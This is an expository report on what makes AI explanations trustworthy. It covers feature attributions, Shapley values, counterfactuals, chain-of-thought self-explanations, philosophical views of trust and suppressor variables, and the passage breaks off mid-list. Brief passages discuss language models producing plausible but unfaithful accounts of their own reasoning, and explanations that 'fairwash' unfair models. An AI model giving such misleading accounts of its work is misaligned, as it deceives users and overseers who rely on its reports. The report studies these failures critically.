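# The Trustworthiness of AI Explanations: Technical Reliability, Transparency and Ethical Soundness

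## What AI explanations are and who uses them

An AI explanation is an account, given to a person, of why an AI system produced a particular output or how the system behaves in general. A bank that declines a loan may send the applicant a list of reasons. Software that reads chest X-rays may highlight the part of the image that most influenced its result, and a chatbot will usually produce a justification when asked. Such explanations date back at least to MYCIN, a medical program of the early 1970s that could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. The modern field, explainable AI or XAI, took shape around a 2016 funding program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues recount in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

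### Why many models cannot be read directly

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. Its designers choose the general form, and an automatic procedure sets the details by fitting the function to past data. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud model with 87 inputs per transaction and 250 decision trees, each a branching series of up to six yes-or-no questions. Each tree has up to 64 endpoints, so the model has up to 16,000. Its owner can print out all of them, but the full explanation of the output for a single payment is a sum of 250 numbers, each with its own chain of conditions. Neural networks are even harder to explain. Their internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt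 and Russell, 2017) notes are extremely difficult to convey to a layperson.

An opaque model is usually called a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps secret. Afroogh and colleagues add that opacity depends on the observer, so a model that its developer can follow may still be opaque to a doctor or a customer.

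One option is to build an interpretable model, which people can read because its form is restricted, for instance to a few rules or a short weighted sum. Rudin's example is a list of three if-then rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release. It uses only age and the number of past crimes, yet it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 factors. The rules show how the model reaches its predictions, so it needs no separate explanation. The other option is to keep a complicated model and apply a second method afterwards to explain it. The result is called a post-hoc explanation, and most of the methods below produce this kind.

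Researchers disagree about whether complex models are necessary. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) started from the view that complex models are often the most accurate on large datasets, which creates a tension between accuracy and readability. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables. In her project on power failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data. She concedes that deep networks have a large advantage on images, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those networks too. Credit data are mostly tables of meaningful variables, so her argument applies more strongly to loan decisions than to the analysis of scans.

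### A loan model with four factors

A small invented case makes the methods easier to compare. It comes from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A lender scores each applicant for the risk of default and declines anyone above a cutoff. The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Zero means even odds, and each extra point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. One declined applicant scores 9.5 points above a reference applicant whom the lender would approve. Four factors make up the gap:

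- A short credit history and high card utilization (the share of the card limit in use) add 4 points, but only when both are present. Either one alone adds nothing.
- A past delinquency, meaning a seriously late payment, adds 3.
- Recent credit inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit, add 2.5.

In symbols, with each factor equal to 1 at the applicant's value and 0 at the reference applicant's value:

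score = reference score + 4 × (history × utilization) + 3 × delinquency + 2.5 × inquiries

The sizes are unrealistic, since 9.5 points multiply the odds of default by more than 13,000, but they keep the arithmetic short. The interaction between history and utilization matters because without it there would be little to work out. In a purely additive model, each factor's contribution is its own term, as Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) note in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo.

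### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of one input, for example by deleting words from a text or graying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the attributions, and they serve as the explanation. Formally, LIME finds the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the real model f on the altered copies, π sets how much each copy counts, and Ω penalizes complexity.

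If a model labels a patient as having flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the label and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. The words with the most weight included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion, a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

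For images, the common form of attribution is a saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. The brightest pixels on the map are those where a tiny change would move the score most. Grad-CAM, a later method, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer and gives a smoother heatmap. *PulmoX-Net*, which classifies chest X-rays, lays such a heatmap over the scan, with red where the image had more influence on the prediction. Its developers caution that the map gives only a coarse location and does not outline a lesion. Rudin makes the more basic objection that location does not show what the model did with the pixels. Her example is a picture of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

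Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applied to a model, they divide a difference in score among the features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a version called Baseline Shapley that suits the loan case. The method starts with the reference applicant's file, switches the features to the declined applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score rises at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average for each feature.

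Four factors can be ordered in 24 ways. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5 in every order, so those are their averages. The amounts that history and utilization add depend on which comes earlier. The earlier of the two adds nothing because the other is still at its reference value, and the later one adds the full 4. Each is the later one in 12 of the 24 orders, so each averages (12 × 4 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 2.

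| Order of switching | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, utilization, delinquency, inquiries | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Inquiries, utilization, delinquency, history | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The four averages sum to 9.5, the whole gap. The textbook formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. For each factor, it takes every set S of the other factors that could already have switched, weights the rise in score from switching the factor next by |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m!, where m is the number of factors, and adds the results. For history, the rise is 4 if S contains utilization and 0 if it does not. Four sets contain utilization, with weights of 2/24, 2/24, 2/24 and 6/24. These weights sum to one half, so the average for history is half of 4, or 2.

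Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not shrink when the model changes in a way that increases that feature's effect. Their own method, SHAP, treats a feature as absent by averaging the model's output over the values the feature might have taken, instead of using a single reference applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the proof does not specify how to switch a feature off, and that different choices give very different numbers. In the loan case, for example, if the reference applicant also had a delinquency, the gap would be 6.5 and delinquency would contribute nothing.

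### Selected reasons and counterfactuals

Many recipients never see the numbers, only selected reasons: a short list of the features that mattered most, as in the notice that US law requires a lender to provide after declining credit. Nair and colleagues' procedure ranks the factors by their Shapley values and reports the largest. If it reported two, the loan applicant would read "past delinquency" and "recent credit inquiries". Someone still has to choose the wording of each reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that a group of card-related inputs can receive a large contribution without showing whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

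A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation does not have to describe how the model works internally.

Suppose the loan model's cutoff is 6 points above the reference score. A counterfactual for the applicant is then: "If your card utilization had been as low as the reference applicant's, you would have been approved." Lower utilization would have removed the 4-point joint penalty, reducing the score from 9.5 to 5.5 points above the reference. A longer credit history would have had the same effect. Without the delinquency, the score would still have been 6.5 points above the reference, and without the inquiries, 7, so neither of the two reasons on the notice would have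 reversed the decision by itself. The notice and the counterfactual are both correct about the same model, but explanation methods can contradict each other more sharply than this.

A decision can have more than one counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several in many situations, partly because some inputs are easier to change than others. For example, an applicant may be able to pay down a credit card within weeks but cannot quickly lengthen a credit history.

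### Self-explanations

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write explanations of their own answers without an outside method. These are called self-explanations. For example, suppose a model has given 30 cm as the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. If a person asks why, it might write that it found the third side with the Pythagorean theorem and added up the three sides.

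Many models also write out steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the same triangle in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The steps are to square the legs, add the squares to get 169, take the root to get 13, and sum the sides. Researchers often treat these steps as an explanation too, which Barez, Wu and colleagues dispute in their title.

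Both kinds of text read like a record of the computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about an account written after the answer. The account comes from a further run of the model, with the answer already among its inputs. This run may not use any of the information that drove the decision, and it could construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

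Researchers disagree about whom explanations are for. Afroogh and colleagues find that some XAI projects are meant to win the trust of end users, others to give developers debugging tools, and others to satisfy regulators.

Developers use explanations to find faults, and the one in the newsgroup classifier is typical. In the loan model, a developer would ask whether the joint penalty reflects a real pattern of defaults or a quirk in a few training records. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), a study of organizations' practice that is now seven years old, found that most explanations in use helped engineers debug their own models and few reached the people the models affected.

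Professional users, such as doctors, loan officers and fraud analysts, must decide whether to follow the system in a particular case. *GFGE* (2026) describes the domain expert's question as whether a prediction fits what is known in the field. Analysts who review the payments flagged by the 250-tree fraud model want an explanation in terms of individual features so that they can override its mistakes quickly. The system has 200 milliseconds to prepare its inputs, score a payment and explain the result.

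Auditors, here including regulators and compliance officers, review decisions after they are made. For the same fraud model, *Extended Empirical Validation* lists their main need as reconstructing the reasoning behind any individual decision from logs that nobody can secretly alter. They may also want evidence about the whole system over time, according to *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026). These two needs correspond to local explanations, which cover one output, and global explanations, which cover the model's general behavior. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives an example from weather and climate models, where a farmer deciding when to plant may need a local explanation and a government body setting water policy may need a global one.

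The affected person usually has the least technical knowledge and the most at stake. Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation should help this person understand the decision, contest it if it is wrong, and see what to change to get a better result next time. An explanation may serve some of these aims better than others. The two-reason loan notice, for example, gives the applicant some understanding of the denial. But Shanklin and colleagues observe that if the lender's file overstated the applicant's card utilization, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry, even though correcting it would take 4 points off the score.

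## What it means for an explanation to deserve trust

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something, and trustworthiness is the property that makes that attitude warranted. A loan applicant may believe a denial notice, but whether the notice is worth believing depends on how the lender produced it, which the applicant usually cannot see. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe Zholia Alemi, who practiced as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without medical qualifications. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know this. A trustworthy person can also be distrusted, for example when a listener disbelieves an honest speaker out of prejudice.

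Some researchers use "trustworthiness" to mean how people perceive a system, as Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*. In that sense, Alemi was trustworthy until someone found her out. The objective sense is more useful for judging explanations, because a misleading explanation can be convincing.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when it is caused by trustworthiness. Their example is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Large budgets often produce both good interfaces and good models, so this trust may turn out well. It is still unwarranted, because the user would trust the model just as much if its predictions got worse and the interface stayed the same. This suggests a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change how good the model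 is, and measure trust again. A larger change in trust means that more of it was warranted.

The same test works for explanations. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports a user study comparing trust under ordinary explanations with trust under persuasive but incorrect ones. Trust stayed high among participants with little AI experience even when the explanations were incorrect, while experts were more skeptical. The least experienced group was small, but the result suggests that much of the novices' trust did not depend on whether the explanation was correct.

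An explanation that exposes a mistake should lower trust in the output, so more trust is a poor goal. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) proposes calibrated trust as the aim, which means avoiding both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust. Many studies, however, assume that explanations raise trust, which the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) calls the explainability-trust hypothesis.

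### Trust in a model and trust in its explanation

An explanation can be good or bad independently of the model it explains. In this report, a model is sound if it does its task well and for acceptable reasons, and an explanation is sound if it gives the recipient an accurate and usable account of what the model did.

Suppose a loan model penalizes applicants who have both a short credit history and high card utilization, and this penalty reflects a real pattern of defaults. The lender tells a rejected applicant that lower utilization would have led to approval. The model and the explanation are both sound if the applicant can pay down the card, apply again with everything else unchanged, and get the loan.

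Now suppose the model is the same, but a faulty lookup table in the software that words the reasons makes it print "insufficient income", although the model does not use income. The decision is as good as before, but an applicant who takes a second job because of the notice does not improve their chances with this lender. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) describes a subtler source of the same fault. Post-hoc methods typically approximate a model, so an explanation may reflect quirks of the method rather than the model's own processing.

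A sound explanation of a bad output can give a user reason to reject it. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with the same experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. A heatmap then shows that the pixels that most influenced the prediction lie far from the lesion. The dermatologist concludes that these pixels are very unlikely to be related to the disease and ignores the prediction.

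Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that is right only 50% of the time on a two-way choice, no better than chance. If the model is right more often for some groups of credit applicants than for others, and an explanation reveals which groups, a lender can use the model for those groups and disregard it for the rest. The explanation doesn't change the model's overall accuracy, but it helps the lender anticipate when the model is likely to be correct.

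In the worst case, both the model and its explanation are unsound. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, warn of "fairwashed" explanations, which make an unfair model look fair. For instance, a model might mark applicants down for living in certain neighborhoods while a simplified explanation attributes the denials to debt. An applicant who reads only the denial notice cannot tell this from a fair decision with an accurate explanation.

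A convincing explanation is weak evidence of a good model unless there is separate reason to trust the explanation. Jacovi and colleagues set two conditions for an explanation to properly produce trust in a model: the user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match what the user already considers acceptable. An unfaithful explanation fails the first condition, and even a clear explanation fails the second if it is given to a patient who doesn't know what good reasoning about skin lesions looks like. People can also base their trust on a record of correct outputs. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends Baron's argument in *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) that a good enough record can justify trust in a system nobody can explain.

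### The contract view

Judging whether an explanation deserves trust requires knowing what a person trusts it to do. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in AI is always trust that some contract will hold, meaning an explicit or implicit commitment about how the system will behave. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if they believe the model can fulfil it and accept being vulnerable to what the model does. Trust therefore requires risk. A loan officer who uses a credit score risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks an undeserved denial, so the two may trust the same model to fulfil different contracts.

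Natarajan, Binns and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say*, apply this to explanations, arguing that an explanation method deserves trust only for the uses it is promised to serve. One example is a recourse tool, which shows people what they must change to get a different decision. Nobody should trust it to report errors in the model or to identify the most important features. Another example is Anchors, a method that approximates predictions with simple rules and comes with no promise about recourse.

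In the loan case, the applicant's card utilization had a Shapley value of 2 points. That is its correct share of the 9.5-point gap between the applicant's score and the reference, but it doesn't predict how much the score would fall if the applicant paid down the card. Paying it down would remove the whole joint penalty of 4 points and bring the score to 5.5 points above the reference, which is below the cutoff of 6 and low enough for approval. An applicant who used the Shapley value as a forecast would expect the score to fall only to 7.5 and would wrongly conclude that paying down the card was pointless.

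Natarajan and colleagues complain that the papers introducing SHAP and counterfactual explanations concentrate on mathematical properties and never specify what the methods are for. Critics then fault the methods for failing at purposes their inventors may never have intended. The complaint is less fair to counterfactuals, because Wachter and colleagues did name aims for them, such as helping people contest a decision, although they did not list uses to avoid.

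A harder problem for the contract view is that a promise can be kept in a way that harms the recipient. Suppose a bank promises that its tool will name a change that would have reversed a credit decision. Lower credit utilization would have reversed it, and the applicant could lower utilization by paying off debt or getting a higher card limit. The tool recommends asking the bank for a higher limit. This recommendation is accurate and fulfills the contract, but it steers someone with a past delinquency toward more borrowing, from which the bank earns interest, when paying off debt would have worked equally well.

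This gap arises because Jacovi and colleagues change the ordinary idea of trust. They start from a definition on which trusting someone means expecting them to serve one's best interest and accepting the risk that they will not. For AI, they replace best interest with a contract. But the idea of a contract does not determine which promises someone ought to make, so a bank that wants an easy contract can promise very little. Jacovi and colleagues do suggest taking contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which cover fairness and effects on individuals. This could bring the recipient's interests back into the contract and would deal with the bank's tool, but the guidelines, rather than the idea of a contract, would then determine what the bank should promise.

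### The function view

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They argue that an AI system can have obligations that come from its functions and don't depend on promises. A thing's function implies how it should work, as a heart should pump blood. These obligations apply only when the thing is functioning normally and in normal conditions. A GPS unit that nobody ever installs in a car, for example, breaks no obligation by failing to guide anyone.

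Their account concerns AI systems in general, but it extends easily to explanations. If the function of denial notices is to let applicants understand and correct decisions, a notice should do that even if the lender promised less. The tool that recommends a higher card limit might fail this standard, depending on whether its function is to help applicants or to sell credit.

Many philosophers doubt that a machine can owe anyone anything. As Durán and Pozzi explain, the usual view is that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, such as the other party's goodwill or commitment. A lamp that does not light up disappoints its owner without betraying them. Kelp and Simion reply with the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His coworkers can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they cannot hold it against him if he stops,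 because he has no duty to bring them. Kelp and Simion suggest that trust adds to reliance an expectation to which some norm entitles people, and that a machine's function can supply that norm. The dispute matters less for explanations than for AI in general, because a lender or a hospital is usually responsible for the explanation, and organizations can certainly have duties to the people they deal with.

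Systems with bad functions pose the more serious difficulty for Kelp and Simion's account. Critics pointed to YouTube's recommender system, which its designers optimized to keep people watching. If it did this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, it would meet all its functional obligations and so seem maximally trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answer that their account is mainly about being trustworthy to do a particular thing. The recommender would be trustworthy to keep people watching, and they think this is the right verdict.

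The answer is consistent, but it shows that the function view also depends on someone specifying the right purpose. Software whose function is to get doctors to accept an AI system's recommendations might be completely trustworthy at writing persuasive explanations. That gives no assurance that its explanations are trustworthy at informing, which is what a doctor needs when deciding whether to accept a recommendation.

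### The monitoring view

Ferrario and Loi start from the idea that trusting someone means relying on them without monitoring them. On their account, an explanation fosters trust in an AI system only if it helps justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief causes the user to monitor the system less. They illustrate the possible cases with four doctors who use the same medical AI.

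| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified belief that the system is trustworthy** | A trained doctor who has used it many times and knows its error patterns | A careful doctor who finds it useful but watches for obvious errors |
| **No justified belief** | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard good things from colleagues | A doctor who started a few days ago and has never used it |

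Only the trained doctor has the kind of trust that explanations are supposed to foster. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations often produce it. Reading an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is a form of monitoring, so a doctor who does this is checking the system more rather than less. Developers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but the improved model's test results are the reason to check it less. They argue that it would be a mistake to treat an explainable model tested on limited data as more reliable than an unexplainable one that succeeded on a much larger and more varied set of cases.

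They argue that explanations are better suited to supporting patients' trust in a doctor and an AI system working together. With the heatmap, the dermatologist caught an error that the AI system would have made alone. If explanations help doctors catch such errors, the pair becomes more reliable and patients have more reason to trust it. Oddly, the public can then trust medical AI because doctors do not fully trust it. Their argument is conceptual, and they call for experiments to test whether explanations make such pairs more reliable.

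The dermatologist's case also depends on the heatmap being reliable, which the monitoring view does not address. The dermatologist uses the heatmap to check the AI system but does not check the heatmap. If the explanation method had highlighted the wrong pixels, the dermatologist would have discarded a prediction that may well have been correct. Not every check can itself be checked, and here the explanation is the last one, so it has to be trustworthy in its own right.

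The view also fits some recipients poorly. A loan applicant who receives a notice about a single decision was never monitoring the lender's model, so the explanation cannot reduce how much they check it, even though the notice can still be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

### The list view

Much of the technical and policy literature lists the properties of a trustworthy system. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists four: explainability, stability, responsibility and being human-centered. The European Commission's guidelines have seven main requirements, including privacy, transparency and accountability. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a list of five: competence, reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity.

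Lists like these are useful reminders of what can go wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that researchers often concentrate on technical precision and neglect social and ethical considerations. A list that includes ethics at least helps readers notice when research neglects it.

Such lists usually don't give reasons for their items, so when two lists differ, as these do, we can't tell from the lists themselves which is right. Some items also don't make sense when applied to explanations. If explainability is part of what makes an AI system trustworthy, it cannot also be what makes the system's explanation trustworthy, because the question is what a good explanation consists of.

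A list also does not help when its items conflict. The most faithful explanation of a neural network would be a complete description of it, but Schuster and Boge point out that this would be too complex for anyone to understand. Each simplification makes the explanation easier to understand but less faithful. They conclude that the right level of detail depends on the context. A researcher debugging a model needs more detail, while a user deciding whether to accept a prediction would generally do better with a simpler explanation. A list that contains both "faithful" and "understandable" does not lead to that conclusion, because it leaves out who the explanation is for and what they want to do with it.

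### A working definition

A definition can draw on each of these views. An explanation is trustworthy for a stated purpose and audience if it is technically reliable, transparent and ethically sound enough for that audience to rely on it for that purpose.

On the contract view, trustworthiness is always for some use. The function view adds that whoever produces the explanation cannot set its purpose alone, since an applicant can expect certain things of a denial notice whether or not the lender mentions them. The monitoring view adds that relying on an explanation means acting on it without redoing the analysis behind it. Trustworthiness has three components because someone who relies on an explanation can be harmed when it is wrong, when they misunderstand it or cannot judge it, or when it works against them.

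A technically reliable explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the model does, and stable, meaning that it stays the same under changes that should not matter. The notice that blamed income shows why faithfulness is necessary. Stability is necessary because if the lender's software gave different reasons each time it was rerun on the same file, the applicant would not know which to act on, even if one set was correct. But stability is not sufficient. Schuster and Boge want each method to give consistent results in related cases and different methods to agree with one another, but warn that all the methods may agree and still be wrong.

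An explanation is transparent if its recipients can understand it, know how it was made and where it fails, and check it. The applicant who mistook a Shapley value for a forecast had a faithful explanation but would still have made the wrong decision. Cheon argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (2025) that algorithms should be explicable because this supports warranted trust among the people subject to decisions and strengthens the autonomy of the people who make those decisions. An explanation that neither group can understand does little for either aim.

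This component's place in the definition is the most open to dispute. Kelp and Simion imagine a prankster who plants false evidence that an entirely trustworthy person is untrustworthy. They argue that the person is still trustworthy, even though nobody should trust them. By the same reasoning, an explanation that nobody can check might be trustworthy even though nobody has grounds to trust it. The argument has some force against including the ability to check, but much less against including the ability to understand. A diagnostic model can detect cancer whether or not patients understand it, but an explanation exists to be understood, so one that its audience cannot follow has failed at its purpose. How much checking an explanation should allow plausibly depends on the stakes and on whether the recipient can rely on an auditor to do it.

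Ethical soundness covers whether an explanation is honest, serves different groups equally well and respects the recipient's interests. Kelp and Simion note that a network of people and machines can treat some groups unjustly even if all the people mean well and all the machines work. The advice to ask for a higher card limit was accurate and easy to understand but harmful, so it fails only on this component. If the audience is the bank's own engineers, it is reasonable to call the advice trustworthy but bad, because for them the effect of a higher limit is just a fact about the model. The applicant, however, is relying on it as guidance about what to do, and for that purpose it does not deserve trust.

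The level required of each component will vary, but strength in one cannot make up for a serious failure in another. For example, if a denial notice gives a false reason, clearer wording makes matters worse because more applicants will understand that reason and act on it.

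## How trustworthiness differs from accuracy

When people call an explanation accurate, they can mean any of four things:

- The model's prediction is correct. For example, the applicant whom a lender's model marked as risky would in fact have defaulted.
- The explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did.
- The explanation is true of the world, meaning that the features it names really are related to the outcome.
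- The explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing.

A trustworthy explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. It also has to be true of the world, but only if the recipient will use it to draw conclusions about the world. An explanation can be trustworthy even if the prediction is wrong, and its plausibility is not evidence for or against its trustworthiness.

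An explanation can be faithful to a classifier even when the prediction is wrong and the explanation is unconvincing. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) takes an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a classifier sorted pictures of wolves and huskies. It was reliable on its own set of images, but only because it responded to snow, which happened to appear in the pictures of wolves. If it labels a husky in snow "wolf", the explanation "snow in the background" is faithful, even though snow does not make an animal a wolf and few people would accept it as a reason. "Pointed ears and a bushy tail" is more convincing, but the classifier ignored both features, and huskies have them too.

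An explanation could also name a real difference between wolves and huskies that zoologists have not yet noticed. Readers would probably reject it, and it would not be faithful because the classifier responded only to snow. Finally, the classifier might correctly label a wolf in snow while buggy explanation software gives the file name as the deciding factor. The prediction would be correct, but the explanation would be unfaithful to the classifier, untrue of the animals and unconvincing to readers.

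For a developer, "snow in the background" is the most useful of these explanations because it shows what to fix. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people should be able to interpret wrong predictions as well as correct ones. They conclude that researchers should not test faithfulness by comparing explanations with the reasons humans would give, since a model that makes a mistake may well have used different reasons.

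### Right for the wrong reason

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models with this kind of flaw. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of their dog pictures and 20% of their cat pictures, then trained neural networks to tell the animals apart. They measured performance as the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, so guessing would score 0.5. The networks scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each kind of picture scored 0.89 on pictures like their own. On pictures where the watermark could not help identify the animal, the first group's score fell to 0.79, while the second group still scored 0.89. Someone who compared only the scores on familiar data would have picked the worse networks.

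All five attribution methods in the study highlighted the watermark, but they also did so for networks that had learned nothing from it, including networks trained on pictures without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training accounted for at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network.

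A developer who saw the highlighted watermark would have correctly concluded that the first group of networks relied on it. But the developer would have concluded the same about the sound networks, so trust in the heatmap would be unwarranted even when the conclusion was correct.

### Plausible but unfaithful

Some methods are designed to produce plausible explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a justification for the model's output. This component learns to produce what a person might have said, which may not reflect how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would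 at least put the judge on guard.

Asking people whether an explanation seems faithful is not a useful test because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. User satisfaction is also a poor guide. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) cites early evidence that "placebic" explanations, which contain no real information, can satisfy users about as well as more informative ones.

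An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The highlighting would help them spot wrong answers, but because it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers, it could not show whether the model relied on, say, a person's name.

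However, faithfulness alone is not enough for most recipients. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, warns that users may find model-faithful explanations opaque or arbitrary, while the explanations they find useful may be only loosely connected to what the model did. It concludes that faithfulness should not be the only standard. This is reasonable if explanations must be useful as well as faithful. If usefulness replaced faithfulness, the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example would have no protection against unfaithful explanations.

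### Suppressor variables

People can also learn something false about the world from a faithful explanation of a correct prediction. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, with examples small enough to work out by hand. The version below comes from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*.

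Let z be the thing to predict, with +1 for a patient who has a disease and −1 for one who does not. Let n be a disturbance that is independent of z. The model receives two features:

x1 = z + n

x2 = n

The first feature, x1, contains the signal z mixed with the disturbance n. The second, x2, contains only n, so it cannot predict z on its own. The best model is x1 − x2, which is always right because (z + n) − n = z. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, which is a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

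*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, a related paper by Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), gives a medical interpretation. Suppose x1 is a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. In an example with invented numbers, the normal level is 3 for men and 0 for women, and half of each group has the disease.

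| Patient | Marker (x1) | Normal level for sex (x2) | Model output (x1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with the disease | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Man without it | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Woman with the disease | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Woman without it | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The healthy man has a higher marker level than the sick woman, so any single cutoff would misclassify at least one of the four patients. Subtracting the normal level fixes this.

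Suppose a clinician asks why the model flagged the man with the disease. His output is 2 points higher than the healthy woman's, and the Shapley values are +5 for the marker and −3 for the sex-specific level. These values describe the formula exactly, but the clinician could easily conclude from the −3 that being male protects against the disease, when men and women get it equally often.

The mistake is to treat a feature's importance to the model as evidence that the feature is related to the disease. The explanation is correct about the model, and complexity does not cause the mistake, since x1 − x2 is about as simple as a model can be. Haufe and colleagues list many methods that can give importance to suppressors, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and counterfactual explanations.

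Another example shows how natural the mistake is. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Their glucose reading follows this rule:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

The diabetes variable is 1 for the 15% of patients who have the disease and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If a patient's reading is 125 and they ate 25 units of carbohydrate, Bayes' rule gives about a 91% chance that they have diabetes. The chance falls to 15% at 50 units and about 0.3% at 75 units, because the breakfast accounts for most of the high reading. Shapley values therefore show a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is correct for interpreting the test, but it does not mean that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

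Haufe and colleagues draw consequences for three common uses of explanations:

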